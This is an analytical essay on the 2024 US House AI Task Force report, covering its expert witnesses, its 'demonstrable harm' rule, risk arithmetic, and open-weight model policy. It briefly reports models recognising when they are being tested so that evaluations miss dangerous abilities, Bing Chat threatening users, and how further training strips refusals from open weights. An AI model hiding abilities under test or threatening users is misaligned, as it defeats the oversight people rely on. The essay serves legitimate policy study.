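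Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought the fear was a mistake. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it makes no sense to imagine it deciding to kill anyone. He accepted that criminals would use AI but thought existing laws and AI-assisted defences could deal with them. His argument is a fair reply to some science fiction but is weaker against the more careful warnings, because a system can do great damage pursuing a badly chosen objective without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense.

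His firm also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it invests in AI start-ups, many of which build on open models. When the Senate published its roadmap in May 2024, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, complained to Axios that it had "little focus on the permissibility of open-source AI" (*Startups and VCs step up their DC game*, 2024). He said the firm was meeting "every corner of Capitol Hill", including House leaders.

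Aidan Gomez is a less predictable sceptic. He and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly all its rivals. He later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that talk of doomsday was a distraction from dangers AI already posed, such as misinformation. Cohere took a similar line in Washington. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) lists bias, disinformation and open competition among the priorities of the company's first head of government relations. Members would have learned from Gomez that not everyone who understood the technology was frightened of it.

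Alexandr Wang's main subject was China. *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2023) concentrated on how the United States could keep its lead in AI and use it for national security. At the time, his company supplied training data and testing to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, which gave him an unusually broad view of the industry and a reason to welcome any law that required more testing. Tom Siebel's company, C3 AI, sells AI software to industrial firms and the armed forces, so he could tell members how large organisations use AI, a different subject from whether a future model might escape control.

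If the seven said in private what they said in public, members heard prominent people seriously disagree about how fast AI would improve, whether a very capable system would be dangerous at all, and whether a government that understood AI poorly would make things better or worse by stepping in. On the question of danger, Andreessen could accept Altman's forecast and still reject Tegmark's conclusion. No known account shows whether Andreessen and Tegmark ever argued these points in front of the members.

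### The panel on open and closed models

The panel on open and closed models addressed the narrower question of whether developers should release open-weight models or keep their models behind a paid service. The answer depends partly on how dangerous the models are, because the developer of a closed model can block a user who seems to be making a weapon.

Helen Toner was the panellist with the closest view of a frontier laboratory. She works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 (he returned within days, and she left). According to CSET, her 2024 TED talk was about making good AI policy even under uncertainty. In September 2024, she told a Senate subcommittee that many people in the leading laboratories thought they might build AGI within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it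 could take as little as one to three years. She said many of the same people thought AGI might, at worst, lead to human extinction.

Her testimony was evidence of what people inside the companies believed, not that they were right. Still, the Task Force needed to know it, and it came from somebody who did not work for an AI company. If she told the panel the same thing, members heard a clear account of short timelines, but they may not have if she kept to the panel's subject.

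Tim Fist studies AI chips and how governments might control them. He told a House committee in 2025 that China was distributing cheap, capable models "close to the frontier", and that this created new security risks. He also thought people had exaggerated the achievement of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models he put about eight months behind the state of the art. He was responding to models released after the Task Force had finished, so his testimony is a poor guide to what he told the Task Force in 2024.

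Irene Solaiman came from Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open-weight models, and Nik Marda came from Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox. Both organisations strongly favour openness. Solaiman had argued in a 2023 paper that "open" and "closed" are two ends of a scale, with several kinds of limited release in between. Marda had worked on technology policy in the White House before joining Mozilla.

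This was a sensible group to discuss the question. Toner and Fist had a background in security, and Solaiman and Marda knew how people use open models. But we can't infer much from someone's views on openness about how likely they think catastrophe is. A person may support publishing the models of 2024 because they are too weak to do much harm, and still expect the models of 2034 to be extremely dangerous.

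### How members could weigh the disagreement

Obernolte told WTOP that Task Force members drew up what he called "the parade of horribles", worked out which of these threats the government had a duty to guard against, and recommended how to do it. His examples were disinformation, national security, cyber fraud and the use of AI to break through digital privacy.

This is a reasonable way to handle fraud, because everyone agrees that fraud happens and the main difficulty is deciding who should stop it. It works less well for a danger whose existence is disputed, because the procedure, as he described it, has no step for asking how likely or how bad the danger is. National security was on the list, so a member could have raised engineered pathogens under that heading, but would then have needed some way to decide between Tegmark and Andreessen.

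No public record shows the Task Force asking any speaker for a probability, a date or a written forecast, or explaining how much weight it gave to one expert over another. In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had at least told reporters after the doomsday forum that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them.

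The method used to combine experts' estimates can change the result a good deal. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The ordinary average is about 5 percent, but the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 1 percent. If the catastrophe were extinction, even a 1 percent chance would justify a lot of precautions, but a legislature might reasonably spend much more to avoid a 5 percent chance. A group that never asks experts for estimates has to weigh their views in some other way, such as by how confident each speaker sounds.

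Such estimates were available. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.), published in January 2024, a month before the Task Force began, reported a survey of 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The combined responses gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the 50 percent date was 2116. A sceptical member could fairly say that this gap shows such forecasts are not worth much. It is also a good reason to ask narrower questions, such as when a model will be able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. If the Task Force had asked Altman, Clark and Gomez that question in 2024 and recorded their answers, Congress could by now be checking them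 against what has happened.

Timing mattered because the Task Force's leaders had assumed they would have plenty of time. Obernolte told The Washington Post that Congress would "chip away at this over the next several years", dealing with short-term, medium-term and long-term harms. Lieu expected a "multiyear process" with a variety of bills. That is a good plan if AGI is decades away, but if the insiders Toner described who expected AGI soonest were right, it would arrive between late 2025 and late 2027, and Congress would have to deal with the long-term harms at about the same time as the short-term ones.

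The members may have discussed all of this. Bera told The Ripon Society that "the more questions we asked, the more questions we had", and some of those questions could well have been about AGI. The questions and answers are not public, and neither are the names of the 40 or more experts missing from the appendix. Any notes that exist may never become public, because members of Congress own the papers of their personal offices and can keep or destroy them.

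## The report's principles and its rule about demonstrable harm

The Task Force met in private, so its published text is the best evidence of what the members agreed about danger. The report opens with seven principles for Congress to apply to any question about AI. Each affects how a legislator would treat a harm that has not yet occurred, though none is specifically about catastrophe.

### The seven principles

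The members advised Congress to check whether a problem is new, promote innovation, protect people from AI's risks and harms, make sure the government uses AI well, leave regulation to the agencies that know each sector, proceed in small steps, and keep humans at the centre of policy.

The report's advice about novelty divides problems into three groups: those that exist only because of AI, older problems that AI has changed substantially, and older problems that AI has left mostly unchanged. This helps Congress avoid duplicating existing laws. For example, stealing money with a forged invoice is already a crime, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the invoice.

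Federal law already bans biological weapons, but a chatbot that let an untrained person do a specialist's work would substantially change that old problem. An AI system that its developer could not switch off would be a new problem, and existing law would help little. A legislator who took the test seriously would therefore focus most on loss of control. But the result of the test depends on what AI will be able to do. In 2024, someone who thought chatbots were no more useful to a terrorist than a library would have classed biological weapons as an unchanged problem, and the test set no date for reviewing that judgment.

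The members listed both innovation and protection as principles but gave no rule for choosing between them. Congress can often have both. For example, a bank can adopt AI and still refund victims of fraud. The two conflict when the only effective protection must come before a model's release and slows its developer.

The members also suggested that AI can help solve the problems it creates. It already does so in computer security. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Companies can use such an agent to find flaws and repair them, but criminals can use it to exploit them, and the experts could not say which side would gain more. Defence against a new virus is slower. AI may help design a vaccine quickly,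 but in 2020 the first COVID-19 vaccine took about eleven months from the publication of the genome to emergency authorisation in the United States. If an AI system escaped control, help from AI would have to come from another system that people had better reasons to trust.

The principle about the government's own use of AI is modestly relevant to catastrophic risk. Agencies that use AI heavily need staff who understand it, and they can require safety tests in their contracts without any new law. The principle of keeping humans at the centre, taken strictly, would rule out any system that people could not overrule, but it is too general for Congress to use in deciding what to do about such a system.

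Sectoral regulation suits harms that resemble something an agency already handles. Agencies mostly learn about harm from complaints, recalls and accidents. They have little to act on when a danger has not yet produced any of these, even if it clearly belongs to their field.

The incremental approach matters most here. The members meant that Congress could not settle AI policy all at once, partly because "we do not know what we do not know". They were not refusing to legislate, as the headline of Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* suggests. Their admission is honest, but it does not favour small steps in particular. It could also justify waiting for experts to assess the risks before taking any step, because small steps are safer only if the first mistakes are small too.

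### Two recommendations about demonstrable harm

The contrast between demonstrable and speculative harm comes much later in the report, in two recommendations on different subjects. The first, on page 154 in the chapter on content authenticity, concerns synthetic content (text, images, sound and video that AI has made or altered) and reads, "Address demonstrable harms, not speculative harms." The second, on page 161 in the chapter on open and closed systems, concerns open models and reads, "Focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats." The report does not define "demonstrable" and does not apply such a rule to AI as a whole.

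The advice is sensible for synthetic content. Deepfake pornography and voice-cloning fraud already have victims, so Congress does not need to speculate about harms to address. Society can also survive most incidents and learn from them. Synthetic content is often speech, and American courts tend to strike down restrictions on speech unless the government can point to an actual problem. A law against a kind of deepfake that has not yet caused harm might therefore be struck down.

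None of these reasons applies well to a pathogen, and for open models the members left out "not speculative harms" and added "physical threats". The natural reading is that a physical threat deserves attention even if nobody has carried it out, which would cover a model that could help make a nerve agent. A stricter reader could take the line to mean only physical threats that somebody has already demonstrated. The members could have prevented this dispute by defining their terms.

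Readers often merge the two lines into one general rule. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collects fifteen responses for the website Tech Policy Press. In one, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had spoken to the Task Force, wrote that the report "prioritizes addressing demonstrable harms over speculative risks". MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, was more careful and listed the advice among the proposals on content authenticity.

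Both recommendations and the incremental principle give Chilson's summary some support. But a member could sign both recommendations without agreeing that Congress should ignore every danger that has not yet materialised, and Lieu, who had signed the statement on extinction, signed them.

### The argument for waiting

The general rule still deserves a proper examination, because plenty of people did hold it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect examples. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in the month the Task Force reported that Congress should depart from existing regulation only once it understood AI's marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what other technology already makes possible. In a 2024 article, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others asked for a high standard of evidence before any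 "highly committal" policy. Stated in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rules have costs, and the costs are certain.
2. A harm that nobody has demonstrated may never happen.
3. If it does begin to happen, Congress can act then.
4. Congress should therefore wait for evidence.

Every rule imposes some burden, but the size of that burden varies enormously. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but say it is a reason to adopt labels sooner, because labels produce evidence. On their account, the burden of requiring companies to register very expensive models would be little more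 than some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues make reporting rules sound cheaper than they are. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also support such rules, but they cite an estimate that running the federal system for mandatory cyberattack reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits are probably much larger. Businesses also worry that reporting requirements will lead to prohibitions. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That is a good answer in principle, but regulators sometimes extend a rule because the administrative system is already in place, even when they have learned nothing new.

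It is also true that an undemonstrated harm may never happen, and Congress could not legislate against everything that somebody fears. But whether a harm has been demonstrated depends on the evidence people have, and that evidence depends on who was looking. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report explaining why. They also point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions, which encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the launch that destroyed it.

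A harm can also be predictable before anyone has seen it. The California experts say nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. Their main example is climate change, which oil companies were modelling decades ago. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted the course of global warming quite accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Tobacco companies had done much the same about cancer.

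These comparisons show that an industry can use calls for more evidence as a delaying tactic, but not that AI companies are doing so. Casper and colleagues set a passage from the California members' letter against SB 1047 beside old testimony about tobacco and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are similar, but by 1965 doctors had strong data linking smoking to cancer, and nobody had comparable data on AI catastrophe in 2024. The California experts say they do not attribute the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers. Several of these developers have published alarming results about their own models.

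The weakest premise is that Congress can act later. Deepfake pornography had been spreading online since late 2017. When the Task Force reported, The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI* noted that several bills against deepfakes had advanced but none had cleared Congress. Obernolte singled out non-consensual intimate images as a problem needing faster action, according to DLA Piper. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a crime, in spring 2025. Congress thus took more than seven years to deal with a harm that was demonstrable, widely hated and fairly simple.

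Congress can move much faster after a shock. It passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But such a law comes after people have died, and legislators write it in a hurry. It would also do little about an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Technology can also become harder to change in the meantime. The California experts cite the early internet, where researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became commercial they were too deeply embedded to remove. The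 parallel is only partial, because AI models are easier to replace than the internet's basic protocols.

Even if all three premises were true, waiting would make sense only if the evidence were likely to arrive before the harm. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become less likely in one respect, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. Tests might therefore miss a dangerous ability. Somebody also has to collect the evidence. The Task Force did not oppose this, and its report has a chapter on research and standards. But by February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 evidence-gathering measures that Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt, a government institute to study AI. The others include independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

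### A break-even calculation

A standard way to compare a certain cost with an uncertain disaster is to ask how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its price. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a rule would cost $5 billion a year, and that the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $10 trillion. The rule breaks even when

reduction in yearly probability × $10 trillion = $5 billion.

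Dividing $5 billion by $10 trillion gives 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. If the rule cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.20 percent a year to 0.15 percent, it would just pay for itself.

The calculation does not always favour regulation. Someone who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01 percent should reject this rule, because even eliminating the danger would be worth only $1 billion a year. But a legislator can support the rule without thinking catastrophe likely, or even expecting it within a lifetime.

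Sceptics reply that nobody can measure such a small change. At 0.20 percent a year, the catastrophe would happen about once in 500 years on average, and at 0.15 percent about once in 670. No experiment could distinguish the two rates, and advanced AI has too little history for past records to do so. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They observe that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much time on alien invasions. But they concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

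The same arithmetic can also justify almost any rule, so whoever chooses the inputs is making the decision. If the loss is $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, the break-even point falls to 0.005 percentage points. If the loss is human extinction, the break-even point falls much further, and a ban on most AI research might pass the test. A subsidy to speed up AI development might also pass, if someone argues that better AI has a tiny chance of preventing a natural pandemic that would otherwise kill billions.

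This reply is a good reason not to treat a break-even figure as proof that a rule is worthwhile, but a much weaker reason to wait. A legislator who rejects the hypothetical rule because of its cost is in effect assuming, even without stating a probability, that it would reduce the yearly risk by less than one in 2,000. The legislator cannot measure that reduction either.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and that experts' guesses may be the best available, but he argues that analysts can handle uncertainty without a single probability. One approach, long established outside AI, is to look for policies that work tolerably well in many different futures, even if they are not ideal in any of them. Cheap rules tend to do well by this standard. If a reporting requirement cost $50 million a year, again an invented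 figure, it would break even at a risk reduction of one in 200,000, which is too small to measure. But a country that adopted the requirement unnecessarily would still have the reports and would lose only a hundredth as much money.

The California experts cite a serious government calculation of this kind, the Stern Review, which the British government commissioned. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5 percent of world output a year, and perhaps as much as 20, while reducing emissions would cost about 1 percent. The review is a good example of acting on a forecast, but AI policy cannot copy it closely, because Stern had a well-tested physical theory and a long record of temperatures. Even so, economists argued for years about the result, largely because it depended on how much weight he gave to people in the distant future.

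### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the assessment Bengio leads, examines the same evidence and was completed on 5 December 2024, twelve days before the Task Force published. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting on limited evidence may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the danger.

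The experts who described the dilemma did not recommend a policy, but the dilemma adds a middle category to the Task Force's contrast between demonstrable and speculative harms. The experts counted scams, non-consensual intimate images, biased outputs and breaches of privacy as well-established harms. They said that evidence was "gradually emerging" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some thought these dangers were decades away, and others thought they might cause harm across society within a few years. The Task Force's terms have no category for harms with growing but incomplete evidence, so a member can call them demonstrable or speculative, depending on which label suits the policy he already prefers.

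Evidence about AI can change quickly. On 20 December 2024, three days after the Task Force's press conference, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note to the finished assessment, warning that AI had gained abilities since his colleagues wrote the text. He said that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on one test that he had until recently thought out of reach. The Task Force could not add a similar note because its work ended when it delivered the report (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*).

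In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to states were actively using AI in cyberattacks, and they listed cybersecurity among the risks with "robust empirical evidence". AI-enabled cyberattacks had moved from an emerging danger to an established one in about a year. The evidence on loss of control still came mostly from laboratories and theory, and they judged in February 2026 that existing systems were not capable enough to cause it. They also warned more strongly about acting too early, saying that a premature measure might be "even harmful" or become entrenched, whereas in 2025 they had said it might be unnecessary. The later edition therefore gives some support both to people who want rules now and to people who would rather wait.

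Researchers at Google DeepMind deal with the dilemma by sorting risks by severity and timing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive proof when the harm would be severe. The researchers postpone work on risks that depend on abilities AI does not yet have, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how an ability will arise. In return, safety research has to speed up along with AI so that people can still anticipate the postponed risks. A legislature could adopt the same position, but it would have to fund the research and check that it was keeping up.

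The California report of June 2025 is the closest comparison to the House report because it was also written for legislators. Governor Newsom asked for it in September 2024, around the time he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, who argued for a high standard of evidence as lead author of the 2024 article, was one of the report's two lead writers. He and his colleagues kept the emphasis on evidence but counted more things as evidence, including simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. They did not say that catastrophe was likely, but they wrote that if those who fear the most extreme risks are right, "and we are uncertain if they will be", the consequences of inaction are extremely serious.

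The experts did not endorse a particular bill, but they proposed ways to get better evidence. One was a system for reporting adverse events, like those for aircraft incidents and bad reactions to vaccines. Developers would have to report a short, clearly defined list of harms, and users could report others voluntarily. Agencies would respond under their existing powers where possible and look for gaps in those powers, which would make sectoral regulation considerably more useful against an unfamiliar danger. Incident reports cannot give much warning of a disaster that happens only once, though reports of near misses might. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a new and much narrower bill by Scott Wiener, SB 53, was meant to put the experts' recommendations into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

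### Triggers the report could have named

Someone who advises waiting for evidence can also say what evidence would end the wait. The House report named no *trigger*, which is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges people to act when it is met. A trigger need not lead straight to a ban. For example, the report might have said that if a specified event occurred, the relevant committees should hold a hearing within 60 days and vote on a bill within a year.

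The members could have chosen a test result, such as a finding by the AI Safety Institute that a model gave an untrained person substantially more help with a biological weapon than a search engine did. They could also have chosen an incident, such as an attack on a hospital or a power station carried out mostly by AI, or a date, as Lieu had done for each report in his commission bill.

The task force could also have adopted a threshold from the AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which a model's dangers would require stronger protection. Anthropic had one that required stricter safeguards for any model able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use CBRN weapons.

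There were reasonable objections to choosing a threshold in 2024. The 2025 international assessment listed "sensible risk thresholds" among the questions researchers still had to answer. The California experts concluded that the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor predictor of danger, and that test results are more relevant but harder to trust. A badly chosen threshold could cause Congress needless alarm or give it false reassurance. But a threshold that triggers a hearing can be less exact than one that triggers a fine, and members who could not agree on a number could still have agreed on the kind of finding that should worry them.

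A trigger based on the companies' own findings would soon have been met. In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May, five months after the Task Force published its report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers took similar precautions that year. None of the developers had shown that a novice could build a weapon, so a member of Congress could still call the harm speculative, and the House report did not specify whether such harm counted as speculative.

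## How the report judged open models

In its chapter on open and closed systems (pages 155 to 161), the Task Force opposed restrictions on open models for the time being. Some people had wanted the government to stop developers from publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of their most capable models. The Task Force relied on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, but it stated the agency's conclusion more strongly than the agency had.

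### What a developer gives up

The members treated openness as a continuum. At the closed end, a company keeps the model on its own computers, and customers reach it through a website or a paid connection. A company can also give the weights to a few vetted researchers, or widen access in stages while it watches for problems. Further along, anyone can download the weights, sometimes under a licence that forbids certain uses. At the fully open end, the developer also publishes the code and the training data. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, uses much the same range.

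A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. The French company Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Developers also cannot see what people do with an open model, because users can run it on their own machines.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. A chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent because its developer trained it to refuse. That training changed the weights, so anyone who has the weights can change them again. A little further training on examples of a model complying with such requests weakens or removes the refusals and leaves most of the model's knowledge intact. People can also get around a closed model's safeguards, but the company may notice, block the user and fix the weakness.

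The benefits come from the same properties. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to an AI company, and researchers can examine a model they could not have built. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at that year's cloud prices, and any university could download them. Open models also help small companies compete, and they reduce the risk that thousands of products will share the flaws of one supplier's model. But someone planning an attack could also use an open model without the AI company seeing it.

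### Marginal risk

An open model might explain how a pathogen spreads, but so might a textbook, so the members looked at *marginal risk*, the danger that the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea to deliberate misuse of open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They asked anyone assessing a danger to:

1. name the threat and the people behind it
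2. establish how large the risk already is
3. establish what defences exist
4. show what open models add
5. consider how easily new defences could respond
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. Those six might still have been right, but they had not shown that open models increased the risk. When the researchers applied the method themselves, they found that open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because users could train them to depict a particular person. For automated searches for software flaws, they found that the added risk was low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. They said this second finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models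 would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which is a reason to read it carefully. But NTIA received 332 public comments and found general agreement that marginal risk, the paper's method, was the right approach.

Under the agency's own, stricter definition, a risk was marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and other technology, and greater for future open models than for those already published. The last condition matters most to anyone considering a ban, because a ban can do little about models that people have already downloaded.

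Neither document discusses AI escaping human control at length. Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote and acknowledged that their framework could not address dangers nobody had thought of. NTIA's definition of a dual-use model, taken from Biden's executive order, includes models that could evade human control by deception, but the agency's discussion of public safety covers only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The members therefore had a method for judging whether an open model would help a terrorist, but little analysis of whether publishing a model would make loss of control more likely.

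### How the baseline decides the answer

The marginal risk of a release is a subtraction:

marginal risk = chance of harm with the new model − chance of harm under the baseline.

The *baseline* is the situation used for comparison, and the choice of baseline can settle the argument. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of mass-casualty attack is 1.6 percent a year after a new open model is released. The figures here are invented.

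| What attackers already have | Yearly chance without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and textbooks | 1.0% | 0.6 points |
| The above, plus closed models | 1.2% | 0.4 points |
| The above, plus earlier open models | 1.5% | 0.1 points |

A critic of open models and the developer of a new one can agree on every number but disagree about which comparison matters. The critic can truthfully say that the new model and its predecessors have raised the risk by more than half, and the developer can truthfully say that this release has barely changed it.

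The baseline also rises with every stronger release. Suppose the government blocks any model that adds 0.2 points or more, and five more developers each publish a slightly better model that adds 0.1. Every release passes, but the yearly risk reaches 2.1 percent, which is 1.1 points above the level with web search alone. If r₀ is the original risk and rₙ the risk after n releases, then

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀.

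The small steps add up to the whole increase, although no single developer caused much of it.

The moving baseline is still the right one for some decisions. If a model with a dangerous ability is already on thousands of hard drives, blocking a second model with the same ability prevents little harm. But a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or computer security needs to know the total risk, which means comparing the present with a fixed earlier date. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

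OpenAI used a comparison of this sort in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Its researchers first trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was more careful than most developers have been, but the outcome depended partly on what competitors, several of them Chinese, had already released.

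### From insufficient evidence to no reason

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government not restrict the weights "at this time" and monitor the risks so that it could act later. NTIA (2024) called for monitoring without mandated restrictions in the headline of its fact sheet.

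The report's own finding was that the same approach showed "no reason to impose restrictions" on open models, though future open systems might need a different approach.

The two conclusions recommend the same thing for December 2024, but they make different claims about the evidence. NTIA said that nobody had proved the case for restrictions, which leaves open whether the case was worth investigating. The members made the stronger claim that the method had revealed no case to prove.

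The members' wording has a good defence. Under American law, the government usually has to justify a restriction, so a legislator can fairly say that an unproven case is no reason to act. NTIA had also written that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than information already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cited two experiments that found no significant increase in access to the information needed for a biological attack. NTIA also thought a ban would stop outside researchers from gathering the evidence the government needed. The members limited their finding to the models of the time by adding the sentence about future systems.

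The objection to the report's wording is that a reason to restrict open models need not be conclusive. Weights cannot be recalled, safeguards can be removed, and later models would be more capable. Each of these facts is a reason for restriction, even if the benefits of openness outweighed all of them in 2024. NTIA had also explained why the evidence was thin. Researchers mostly studied models that were already public, so evidence of danger might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. The agency said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

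Finding no evidence of danger is more reassuring when the search was likely to find it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a legislator initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some published model is seriously dangerous. If testers would recognise such a model 90 percent of the time and have found none, the legislator's estimate should fall to about 1 percent. If they would recognise it only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. NTIA's description of the government's capacity was closer to the second case.

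The members' version is therefore defensible as advice to Congress for that winter, but it does not accurately describe what the Commerce Department had found. The difference matters for later decisions, because a legislator who reads that there is no reason to act, rather than that the evidence is insufficient, may not ask who is collecting more evidence.

### What became of the monitoring

The task force recommended that Congress keep monitoring the risks of open models. It also advised concentrating on demonstrable harms and physical threats, and made a separate recommendation on CBRN weapons. NTIA had a much more detailed plan. For each danger, including unlikely ones, the government would choose indicators to watch, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. It would also measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open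 model matching it, when officials can see what is coming and still act.

No known statute gives an agency the standing job of monitoring open-weight models. The closest attempt is Obernolte's bill to write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in 2025. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

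The executive branch has done some monitoring on its own authority. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, and with it the instructions that had produced the Commerce report. But in its AI Action Plan that July, the White House asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. It also encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, while leaving the decision to each developer. Federal policy has been close to what the Task Force recommended, with support for openness and some testing. It has no agreed threshold at which a test result would lead to action, and a future administration could end the testing without asking Congress.

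### Chinese open-weight models

On the day Trump revoked the order, about five weeks after the Task Force published its report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight model that works through problems step by step. By August 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were competing with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheap models that customers could adapt and run themselves (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The U.S.-China Commission found that Chinese models led the usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, two of the main places to get models, according to The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

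These releases weakened the argument for restricting American models. Under NTIA's third condition, a Chinese model raises the baseline as much as an American one does, so an American developer can cite it to argue that its own release adds little. NTIA had also noted that a US ban would leave foreign weights online. Webster doubts that Chinese releases are guaranteed to continue, because Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for openness but also for "security and controllability", and Beijing has not decided how to balance them. If Beijing restricted new releases, American decisions about open models would matter more again.

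The House responded mostly to the models' country of origin. In April 2025 its Select Committee on China proposed barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. A year later, the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began to examine how American companies were using such models, according to Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

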